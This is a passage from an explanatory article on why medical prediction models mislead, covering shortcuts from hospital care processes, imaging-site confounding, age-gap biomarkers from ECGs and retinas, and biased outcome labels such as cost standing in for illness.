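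To compare doctors and the model fairly, researchers would have to give both the same unselected recordings and background information, and ask each for a probability of death. The sepsis study came close, but it used health records instead of X-rays or ECGs. Neither Sau and colleagues nor Lukyanenko and colleagues compared their models with doctors' forecasts.

Van de Leur, Bleijendaal and colleagues (2022) made the closest comparison for ECGs in *Electrocardiogram-based mortality prediction in patients with COVID-19 using machine learning*. They predicted which patients admitted with COVID-19 would die in hospital, both from human readings of the ECG, such as low voltage or extra heartbeats, and with a neural network trained to predict death from the raw traces. The people who read the ECGs didn't make forecasts themselves. The two methods performed similarly, and the researchers judged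 that ECG-based models had limited value beyond age and sex.

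## Predictions that reflect how patients are cared for, not their disease

Doctors order most of the X-rays, ECGs and blood tests in hospital records, often because they are worried about the patient. A doctor who suspects a serious infection may order blood tests in the middle of the night, repeat them a few hours later and move the patient to a closely watched ward. These times, places and orders stay in the data even if nobody writes the suspicion down. Patients who worry their doctors die more often, so a model trained to predict death can learn to detect signs of that worry instead of the disease.

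These traces are process signals, shortcuts that come from how hospitals deliver care rather than from the disease. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured how strong such signals can be in the records of 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia. Patients with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. A model could largely separate the two groups just by counting entries.

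Process signals can make a model appear to detect something that the doctors it learned from missed. Suppose a doctor orders an ECG at 4 am because a patient looks grey and sweaty, then reads the trace as normal. If the ward's ECG machine leaves a recognisable pattern in its recordings, the model can learn that such recordings often come from patients who die. Its score would then add information to the doctor's reading, even though the doctor had already noticed that the patient was ill. The test of added information can't detect this problem, because the doctor's reading describes only the trace and doesn't record the worry that led to the ECG.

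### When doctors order blood tests

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the results and the timing of laboratory tests predicted whether patients would be alive three years later. They used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals over one year. For each type of test, one model used the result, and another used the hour and day of the week the test was ordered and the time since the patient last had the same test. Both models also used age, sex and race. For 174 types of test, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone. Timing was a better predictor than the result for 118 of them, or 68%.

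The white blood cell count, which doctors use to look for infection, is a good example:

| White-cell count | Timing of the test | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the last one | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low | At least a year after the last one | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high | At least a year after the last one | 95.3% |

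Doctors rarely order this test at 4 am, or twice within a day, unless they think the patient is ill. Night-time tests are also more common among patients staying in hospital, which explains some, but not all, of the difference in survival between hours. Ordering certain other tests is a sign of good health. For 22 of the 272 types of test in the study, including cholesterol tests, patients who had the test were less likely to die than those who didn't, because doctors typically order these tests at routine check-ups.

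Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, with one type of test in each, so the 68% figure doesn't apply to a model that uses a patient's whole history. The hour of a test could also be predictive partly for biological reasons, since certain blood values rise and fall over the day.

### Predicting from the hospital bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well networks could predict death in hospital from doctors' actions alone. They used administrative records of the first day's charges from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. A charge for a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle, shows that someone ordered the test but not whether the result was abnormal. The researchers compared their networks with published ones that used full medical records, including test results, vital signs and doctors' notes.

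| Outcome | AUC from first-day charges | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The networks that used charge data were at a disadvantage, since a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm had only half an hour of charges on the first day. But the two sets of networks were tested on different patients, and similar scores don't prove that the full-record networks relied on doctors' actions. Doctors order tests because of what they see in the patient, so a network could reach much the same prediction from blood pressure and laboratory results. A better test would use one group of patients with both kinds of data and check whether the measurements improve a prediction that already uses the orders.

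A model that relies on orders can also mislead the doctor who placed them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues give the example of a doctor who orders a test for a condition with a poor prognosis. The result is normal and the doctor rules the condition out, but the model still reports a high risk because of the order. The doctor may then order more tests to find out why, and those orders could raise the model's estimate further.

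### Hospitals and scanners in the image

Researchers can separate the time of a laboratory test from its result, but in an X-ray, the signs of disease and the traces of care are in the same pixels. Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers examined how networks use this mixed information. Both took their labels from radiologists' reports, which are expert judgments, but a network trained on deaths or pain scores would have access to the same traces of care.

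In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. According to the radiology reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for detecting pneumonia on the combined test set.

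A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on that set, but its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. Networks trained on a single hospital's X-rays did about as well at that hospital (0.802 and 0.750), so the high combined figure came largely from telling the hospitals apart. On X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, the network trained on both had an AUC of 0.815.

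Another network recognised the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, partly from the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right.

Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at each hospital, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.732 on those from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals but was only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana collection included just 39 pneumonia cases, so its AUCs are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 (P < 0.001).

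### Matching: a worked example

Researchers can remove a process signal from a test by choosing patients so that the signal is equally common in those with and without the disease. Suppose a hospital X-rays the hips of 1,000 patients on two scanners:

| | Fracture | No fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department's scanner | 80 | 120 |
| Outpatient clinic's scanner | 20 | 780 |

A network that has learned only to recognise the scanner gives every emergency patient a high score and every clinic patient a low one. Of the patients with fractures, 80% get a high score, compared with 120 out of 900, or 13.3%, of the others. If ties count as half, the AUC is

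(1 + 0.80 − 0.133) / 2 = 0.83.

The researchers build a matched test set by pairing each patient who has a fracture with one who doesn't, from the same scanner. Each group now has 80 emergency patients and 20 clinic patients. The two groups' scores are identical, so the AUC falls to 0.5.

A second network ignores the scanner, finds 70% of fractures and raises a false alarm for 10% of the other patients. Its AUC is (1 + 0.70 − 0.10) / 2, or 0.80, both before and after matching. In the original test, it would have scored lower than the network that can't detect fractures.

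*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a network trained on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai.

| Test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital process variables | 0.52 |

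The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Without any image, the process variables (including the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority) predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image didn't improve this. The network could also identify the scanner model from the X-ray with an AUC of 1.00. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, misreports this result as showing that the scanner perfectly predicts fractures.

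The network in this experiment had little chance to learn to detect fractures, because the researchers shrank the images to 299 by 299 pixels and only 572 of the training X-rays came from patients with fractures. The experiment therefore doesn't show that networks can't detect them. The researchers repeated the matching with a stronger network, which another group had trained on emergency patients in Adelaide, Australia. It zoomed in on the hip joint at much higher resolution, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so matching ruled out fewer shortcuts.

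Matching can balance only recorded factors. If a doctor ordered an X-ray because of how the patient was standing, that reason won't be in the data.

A doctor who doesn't know that a model relies on process signals may count the same evidence twice. In the worked example, 40% of emergency patients have a fracture, which is odds of 2 to 3. Across all patients, a high score is six times as common in those with fractures as in those without. A doctor who knows the 40% rate and treats the score as new evidence would multiply the odds by six to get 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of a fracture. The real chance is still 40%, because every emergency patient gets a high score.

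### Process-only baselines and earlier deadlines

An easier audit is to train a model on process variables alone. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* did this for a network that predicts heart attacks. A baseline model given only the ECG machine's location, software version and cart number reached an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing. This makes those three details unlikely shortcuts, but it doesn't exclude others, such as the hour of the recording. A high AUC would be harder to interpret, because it would show that a shortcut was available but not whether the network had used it.

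Baselines can also expose information that wouldn't exist yet when a doctor needed the prediction. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained simple models on diagnostic codes, which hospitals finalise only after a patient is discharged or dies. A logistic regression using only the codes from a Boston hospital's admissions predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.976. Its strongest predictors included codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

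Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 92 published models that predicted events during a hospital stay from the same Boston database or its predecessor. Of these, 37 used diagnostic codes from that same stay as inputs. In one of the researchers' own models, a code for a superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th in usefulness, perhaps because doctors document minor problems more carefully when a patient is stable.

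Researchers can check whether a model's warnings came before the doctors acted. Epic Systems, a maker of medical record software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, and the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the model's alerts in two emergency departments in 2023 had a median lead time of 0 minutes.

The second version did better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, where its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When they moved the deadline for a warning from the onset of sepsis to the doctors' first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test, the AUC fell only slightly, to 0.80–0.90, so the model doesn't depend mainly on those orders.

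The model could still be using earlier signs that doctors were concerned, such as other blood tests they had ordered. The label also depends on doctors, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. The model may therefore be partly predicting which patients doctors will suspect have an infection.

This model updates its scores every 15 minutes, and its AUC also depends on how researchers count them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, obtained an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. Patients who stay longer have more chances of a high score, so the 0.86 may partly reflect length of stay.

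### Negative controls and covered images

A negative control is an outcome a valid model should be unable to predict, or an input it should be unable to use. *DoAtlas-1* (2026) studies causal effects, not prediction models. Its negative controls are pairs of exposures and outcomes that should be unrelated, and it reports how often the analysis finds a significant link between them anyway. It also uses positive controls, which are well-established relationships the analysis should find. With negative controls alone, a method too weak to find anything would pass.

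Researchers can check a prediction model by training the same network on the same images to predict something that the disease can't explain. For example, a network trained on knee X-rays predicted beer drinking. A study of sudden cardiac death did a similar check using deaths without a dangerous heart rhythm.

The control outcome should involve the same care process as the real one but not the same biology. To audit a network that predicts heart attacks from emergency ECGs, researchers could test whether it can also predict which patients had a broken wrist. Those patients come through the same department, but a broken wrist shouldn't leave a distinctive mark on an ECG. If the network could identify them even among patients of the same age and sex, the ECGs would have to contain other clues, perhaps about which room or machine was used. That result wouldn't show how much the heart-attack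 predictions depend on those clues. If the network couldn't identify them, it could still be using a clue linked to heart attacks but not to broken wrists.

Covering part of an image is a negative control on the input. For *Mask of truth* (2024), researchers trained and tested networks on chest X-rays with the lungs covered, and on X-rays showing only the lungs. They did the same with the optic disc, the part of the eye where doctors look for glaucoma. A network that still detects pneumonia with the lungs covered must be using something else. The researchers also enlarged the covers step by step, which is useful because a tight cover leaves the outline of the lungs visible.

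A model that does well when shown only the lungs may still be using shortcuts, because clues to the hospital can be almost anywhere in an X-ray. Zech and colleagues' network processed each X-ray as a grid of 49 overlapping regions. In X-rays from the NIH, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

### Testing at new hospitals

Testing a model at a new hospital, as with the knee model at a new clinic, can expose only the shortcuts that don't work there. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, and the tube shows up on later X-rays. A network that learned to look for the tube could score well at every hospital that treats the condition this way, but miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who haven't been treated yet.

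A lower AUC at a new hospital doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut either, because the patients may have milder disease or the radiologists may write their reports differently. In Zech and colleagues' data, the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

Building a model for a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The two departments used different brands of portable X-ray machine, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

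A better safeguard is to use tests that every participant has on a schedule, whether or not a doctor is worried. The chest X-rays for CXR-risk came from cancer-screening trials that tested people this way.

### When a process signal is worth using

For some purposes, a process signal is as good as any other. A hospital manager deciding how many nurses to schedule needs an accurate forecast of how ill the patients will be, and it doesn't matter whether that forecast is based on the patients' blood tests or their doctors' behaviour. For 127 of the 210 types of test where Agniel and colleagues could use two consecutive results, timing and results together predicted survival better than either did alone. They suggest that insurers could use such signals to forecast costs, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using models trained on charges for planning and staffing.

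These predictions stay accurate only while hospital routines stay the same. If a hospital began taking blood from every patient at 4 am, the time of a test would no longer show which patients doctors were worried about. Doctors could also weaken the signal by waiting for the model's warning before ordering a test.

As long as hospital routines stay the same, such a model might predict deaths better than the doctors whose orders it uses. It can learn from thousands of patients how often a 4 am test precedes a death, and combine the suspicions of several doctors and nurses. But if nobody notices that a patient is ill, nobody orders the test, and the model has no signal to use. So even an accurate forecast based on orders can't show that the model detects something in patients that clinicians miss.

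Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose using a model of doctors' actions to look for such cases. Suppose this model predicts that a patient is at low risk, based on what the doctors did after a CT scan of the lungs, while a model that reads the scan itself predicts a high risk. Either the scan model is wrong or the doctors have missed something, such as a blood clot, and a second look at the scan could show which.

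## Age estimated from ECGs and retinal photographs

To train a network to predict death, researchers need patients they have followed for years, and most are still alive at the end. Age is a more convenient label because it is exact and hospitals already record it for everyone. Several research groups have therefore trained networks to estimate age from an ECG or a photograph of the retina, and then studied the errors.

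The age gap is the estimated age minus the real one. If a network estimates from an ECG that a 50-year-old is 60, the gap is 10 years. Researchers often interpret such a gap as a sign that the person has aged faster than usual and has a "biological age" higher than their calendar age. Calendar age can't confirm this, because measured against it the gap is just an error. Researchers usually test the interpretation by checking whether people with large gaps die sooner, so they use the outcome label only after training.

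### ECG age

*Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs* (Attia, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network developed on one ECG from each of 499,727 Mayo Clinic patients and tested on 275,056 others. Its age estimates were off by an average of 6.9 years. Among 100 patients with ECGs spanning at least two decades, high blood pressure, coronary disease and a low ejection fraction were more common in those whose ECG age exceeded their real age by more than 7 years.

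One of these patients had several heart attacks, and his ECG age was well above his real age. At 54 he received the heart of a 16-year-old donor, and his ECG age fell to 50. It fell again after he lost weight and stopped taking blood pressure and diabetes drugs. Because his ECG age was still far above the donor's age after the transplant, the network seems to respond to more than the age of the heart muscle. But this is a single case, and the study did not test whether the gap between ECG age and real age predicts death.

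Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor*, tested whether age estimated from an ECG predicts death. They trained a network on patients of a telehealth service in Minas Gerais, Brazil, and tested it on 218,169 others, with an average error of 8.4 years. Compared with patients whose ECG age was within 8 years of their real age, those whose ECG age was more than 8 years too high died at 1.79 times the rate, and those whose ECG age was more than 8 years too low died at 0.78 times the rate, after adjustment for age and sex.

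Adjusting for high blood pressure, diabetes and smoking did not change the hazard ratio of 1.79, but these patients had reported their own conditions, and self-reports are often a poor record of who is ill. The researchers also tested the network on about 14,000 Brazilian public servants whose blood pressure and blood sugar had been measured. In that group, the same adjustment reduced the hazard ratio from 1.75 to 1.56.

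The gap also predicted death among telehealth patients with normal ECGs (hazard ratio 1.53). Among public servants with normal ECGs, the adjusted hazard ratio was similar (1.49), but its 95% confidence interval was wide (0.91 to 2.43) because only 19 people in the older-looking group had died.

### Retinal age and face age

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on retinal photographs from the UK Biobank and EyePACS, an American eye-screening programme (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017). According to *Integrating electrocardiogram and fundus images for early detection of cardiovascular diseases* (2025), the networks were particularly good at predicting age, sex, smoking and systolic blood pressure.

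Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Retinal age gap as a predictive biomarker for mortality risk*, trained a network to estimate age from 19,200 retinal photographs of 11,052 UK Biobank participants. They chose participants with no medical history so that the network would learn what healthy ageing looks like. Its average error was 3.55 years. Among 35,913 other participants, each additional year in the retinal age gap (estimated age minus actual age) was associated with a 2% higher death rate after adjustment (95% confidence interval 0% to 3%). The researchers found no significant link with deaths from cardiovascular disease or cancer. In an earlier preprint, *Retinal Age as a Predictive Biomarker for Mortality Risk* (2020), which divided the participants differently, the risk of death increased only when the gap exceeded 3.71 years.

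The retina may be no better a guide to age than the ECG, because the two groups had different age ranges. UK Biobank participants were roughly 40 to 69 years old, while Lima and colleagues' test patients in Brazil were spread evenly from 16 to 85. If the UK Biobank ages were also evenly spread, guessing the middle age for everyone would be wrong by an average of about 7 years there and 17 in Brazil, and each network roughly halves that error.

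More recent retinal results are also modest. *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* reports hazard ratios of 1.03 to 1.20 per standard deviation of the gap for death and several diseases. Adding the gap to known risk factors significantly improved the fit of the regression for all of these outcomes, but the C-index rose significantly only for death, stroke and chronic lung disease.

Developers have applied the same idea to photographs of faces. They trained a network called FaceAge on 58,851 healthy people and validated it on 4,906 cancer patients, according to *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age*, a review. The cancer patients looked 4.79 years older than they were, on average, according to *Skin aging*, another review. They may have aged faster, or cancer and its treatment may have changed their faces. In *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age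 Following Radiation Therapy*, a study of early-stage lung cancer, each extra decade of face age went with a 39% higher death rate, while calendar age was not a significant predictor after adjustment for other clinical factors. A doctor can also see the patient's face, so a photograph may add less to a doctor's judgment than to a written record.

### Estimates shrink towards the average

When an ECG leaves a patient's age in doubt, a network trained to minimise its error gives an estimate closer to the average age of the patients in its training data. It therefore tends to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. A network that learned nothing from the ECG might estimate everyone's age as 56, and its age gap would be +16 for a 40-year-old and −24 for an 80-year-old, whatever their health.

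Barthels, Verhofstadt and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-predicted ECG age gap as a biomarker*, measured this effect in a network they had trained and tested at a Belgian hospital. On average, its estimates followed the line

estimated age = 17.7 + 0.675 × real age.

A typical 40-year-old was read as 44.7, and a typical 80-year-old as 71.7. The usual correction compares each patient with others of the same age by subtracting the typical estimate:

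corrected gap = estimated age − (17.7 + 0.675 × real age).

Suppose the network estimates a 40-year-old's age as 46 and an 80-year-old's as 74. The raw gaps are +6 and −6, which makes the younger patient look unhealthy and the older one look healthy. The corrected gaps are +1.3 and +2.3, so both look slightly old for their age, the 80-year-old more so. Barthels and colleagues also subtracted the average gap that remained at each year of age, because the true relationship isn't quite a straight line.

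The correction reversed several of their results. They divided patients into those the network read as much younger than expected, about right, or much older:

| Share of patients with the condition | Read as younger | About right | Read as older |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, raw gap | 70% | 62% | 57% |
| High blood pressure, corrected gap | 55% | 63% | 70% |
| Diabetes, raw gap | 24% | 22% | 21% |
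| Diabetes, corrected gap | 19% | 22% | 27% |

Patients with a positive raw gap, meaning the network estimated them to be older than they were, survived longer because most of them were young. After correction, a positive gap was associated with earlier death.

Correcting the age gap for shrinkage makes almost no difference if the regression already includes real age. In such a regression, each year of gap raised the death rate by 2.0% whether or not the gap was corrected, and by about 1.4% after further adjustment for sex and known risk factors. Shrinkage therefore doesn't invalidate the results of Lima and colleagues or Zhu and colleagues, who adjusted for age.

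Shrinkage affects how to read Lima and colleagues' 8-year cut-off. Judging from their summary figures, the network typically estimated a 20-year-old's age as about 27 and an 80-year-old's as about 75. To count as "older", a 20-year-old therefore needed an estimate only about a year above the typical one for that age, while an 80-year-old needed one about 13 years above it. The hazard ratio of 1.79 thus combines small deviations in young people with extreme ones in old people. Shrinkage also explains why the "older" group had the lowest average age, 42. This would happen even without the explanation Lima and colleagues suggest, that older people with high ECG ages had already died.

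The correction can also make a network look more accurate than it is. It lowered the average error of Barthels and colleagues' network from 7.9 to 6.6 years, but only because the formula uses the patient's real age. The same correction would reduce the error to zero for the network that estimates everyone's age as 56.

The corrected gap still includes errors unrelated to ageing, such as those from a noisy recording. The Belgian network relied most on the P wave, a small bump in the trace that disappears in a common rhythm disorder called atrial fibrillation. About 10% of the patients it estimated as older had an abnormal rhythm, compared with 3% of those it estimated as younger. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a condition that doctors can already detect from the ECG. The gap could also reflect which patients doctors choose to test and with which machine, as with other predictions from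 hospital records.

### The accuracy paradox

If a network estimated everyone's age perfectly, the age gap would always be zero and couldn't be used to assess health. Making the age estimates more accurate can therefore make the gap a worse marker of health.

Suppose a scan has two features that change with age. The first indicates a person's age with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2 years and is unrelated to health. The second indicates age with an error that has a standard deviation of 5 years and depends entirely on health. To minimise its error, a network would give the first feature a weight of 0.86 and the second a weight of 0.14. Its error would be 1.9 years, but the correlation between its age gap and health would be only 0.37. A network that used only the second feature would have an error of 5 years, but its age gap would measure health exactly.

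Much of the evidence for this paradox comes from other measurements. Zhang, Vallerga and colleagues (2019), in *Improved precision of epigenetic clock estimates across tissues*, estimated age from chemical tags on DNA that change over a lifetime. As they increased the training samples from 335 to 12,710, the estimates became more accurate, but the statistical evidence linking the gap to death weakened. Their most accurate method gave hazard ratios of 1.08 and 1.00 per five years of gap in two groups of older Scots, neither significantly different from 1. Two older, less accurate methods gave significant hazard ratios of 1.09 to 1.19.

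However, a second method that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same large samples gave hazard ratios of 1.20 and 1.25. These were higher than the older clocks' ratios, and they fell short of statistical significance only because the estimates were less precise. Differences in the mix of white blood cells in the samples also partly explained the older clocks' link to death. The study therefore shows that a more accurate clock can be a worse marker, but not that it always is.

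Schulz, Siegel and Ritter (2025), in *Brain-age models with lower age prediction accuracy have higher sensitivity*, found the same pattern in brain scans from 46,381 UK Biobank participants. A simple linear model estimated age less accurately than two large neural networks, but its age gap differed more between healthy people and those with conditions such as depression or Parkinson's disease. When they restricted the linear model further, it relied more on total grey matter volume and, up to a point, became better at separating patients from healthy people. They argue that training for accuracy favours features that vary little between people of the same age, although those that vary more are often the ones that disease affects.

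Inaccuracy alone does not make a network's gaps informative, since random guesses would also produce large gaps. *A systematic review of multimodal brain age studies* found no overall relationship between how accurately models estimated age and how well their gaps reflected differences in health and other traits. Lima and colleagues' results also show that the two are only loosely connected. Their network's gap predicted death among the public servants even though its age estimates were wrong by 8.4 years on average. Calling everyone 52 would have been wrong by about 7 years on average, as the public servants' ages had a standard deviation of 9 years.

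### Training on age or on death

Training on death is a more direct way to predict death than training on age. Training on age rewards a network for learning harmless changes that come with age, but not for learning a dangerous sign that is equally common at 30 and 70. In *Towards artificial intelligence-based learning health system for population-level mortality prediction using electrocardiograms*, a model trained on death predicted death within a year with an AUC of 0.826 using the ECG, age and sex, compared with 0.716 using age and sex alone.

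That study doesn't include an age gap, and there appears to be no published comparison of the two approaches on the same patients' ECGs. The closest substitute comes from a Brazilian telehealth service. A regression with age, sex and Lima and colleagues' age gap predicted death within a year with an AUC of 0.80. Lukyanenko and colleagues' models, which were trained to predict death, had a C-index of 0.79 without the ECG and 0.82 with it. The measures and test patients differed, but the figures suggest that the age gap added little to age and sex.

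*Epigenetic age acceleration and mortality risk prediction in U.S. adults* compared two kinds of DNA clock on the same people. GrimAge, designed to predict how long people live, had a hazard ratio of 1.50 for death. The Hannum and Horvath clocks, trained on calendar age, had ratios of 1.16 and 1.13. The clock most closely correlated with calendar age (0.90) did not significantly predict death, but neither did the one with the lowest correlation (0.60).

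An age model is easier to train, and Lima and colleagues think patients would also find an ECG age easier to understand than a probability of death.

### What would validate a biological age?

No expert can say what a person's biological age is. In Lima and colleagues' study, three doctors looked at 134 pairs of ECGs from people of the same real age and tried to pick the ECG to which the network had assigned the higher age. Their majority vote was no better than chance. Success would only have shown that they could imitate the network. Zhang and colleagues point out that biological age has no clear definition, and Barthels and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true values to check their gaps against.

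To be a valid measure of ageing, the gap between estimated and real age must predict death after adjustment for real age. But passing this test only shows that the gap measures risk. Kidney failure and heavy smoking also predict death, and neither is considered a measure of age.

A stricter test is whether a year of gap raises the death rate as much as a year of real age. In Barthels and colleagues' data, each year of corrected gap raised the death rate by 2.0%, while each year of real age after 50 raised it by 10.2%. At those rates, a 60-year-old whose ECG looked ten years too old for their age would have about the same risk of death as a typical 62-year-old. Random error in the gap weakens its link to death, so true biological age could have a larger effect. But a 60-year-old who is told that their heart is 70 would probably still overestimate the danger.

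Different measures of biological age should also agree. *Longitudinal fundus imaging and its genome-wide association analysis* (2023) compared a retinal age with an age calculated from blood tests in the UK Biobank. Their correlations with real age were 0.87 and 0.82. If real age were all they had in common, their correlation with each other would be about 0.87 × 0.82, or 0.71. It was 0.72, and the two age gaps (estimated age minus real age) were almost unrelated. Either the gaps are mostly noise, or the eyes and the blood age independently of each other and a person has no single biological age to measure.

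Showing that someone is ageing faster also requires more than one recording. A person whose ECG has looked ten years older than they are since the age of 20 may have been born with an unusual heart. Schulz and colleagues cite research suggesting that brain-age gaps mostly reflect such stable differences. Researchers would need to show that the gap between estimated and actual age widens over time in people whose health later declines.

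Attia and colleagues' repeated ECGs are a start, but one young woman's ECG age rose when she was critically ill and returned to her real age once she recovered. A measure that can rise and fall within a few years seems to reflect illness at least as much as ageing.

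## Outcomes that are mismeasured, changed by treatment or never observed

Illness and death are harder to use as labels than calendar age. A hospital may record what a patient's care cost but not how ill the patient was. Treatment may have changed the outcome, so a dangerous condition looks safe in the data. Or doctors may have looked for the outcome only in patients they were already worried about.

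A model trained on outcomes with any of these faults can do well on held-out data and still give bad advice, because the held-out labels have the same fault.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so they use algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one.

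The team had the commercial algorithm's inputs, scores and training target, which outside researchers rarely see, as well as records of the patients' later health. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Each year, the algorithm gave every patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

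Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, less well controlled diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to qualify.

The reason was that the algorithm's developers had used medical spending in the following year as the label. The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than white patients'. All of these patients had insurance, but poorer people can still have trouble travelling to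 a clinic or taking time off work. Trust may also matter. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

Better predictions of cost wouldn't help. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year in one group and $1,600 in another. If two patients, one from each group, both receive $8,000 of care a year, the first has four conditions and the second has five. A model that predicted costs perfectly would give them the same score.

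To estimate how much this affected the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### What changing the label did

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same hospital's data. One predicted total cost, one predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. On held-out patients, the top 3% according to the total-cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending and were 14.1% Black. The top 3% according to the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of spending and were 26.7% Black. The new label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although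 either model could pass for a reasonable measure of who needs help. (The 46.5% in the simulation is higher partly because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict.)

The manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked. The manufacturer and the researchers developed a label that combined cost with chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% according to the article, and by 84% according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*.

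Doctors could correct the algorithm's ranking but did so only slightly. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

A count of chronic conditions is a flawed label too, because it includes only the conditions a doctor has diagnosed. Someone who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses as well as lower costs, so the count, like cost, may understate how sick they are. The count also doesn't measure how much the programme would help. A patient with six conditions that a nurse can't improve may benefit less than a patient with two that a nurse can, although health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit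 most.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) argued in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health data measure both outcomes and inputs imperfectly, so a model can reproduce existing errors and even magnify them. For example, a stroke appears in a hospital's records only if the patient came in and a doctor recognised it. If doctors often miss strokes in young women, a model trained on those records will learn that young women seldom have strokes. Doctors who trust the model will then scan fewer young women, and the next set of records will contain even fewer of their strokes.

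### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

An accurately recorded outcome can still mislead, because it depends on how doctors treated the patient. The best-known example, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

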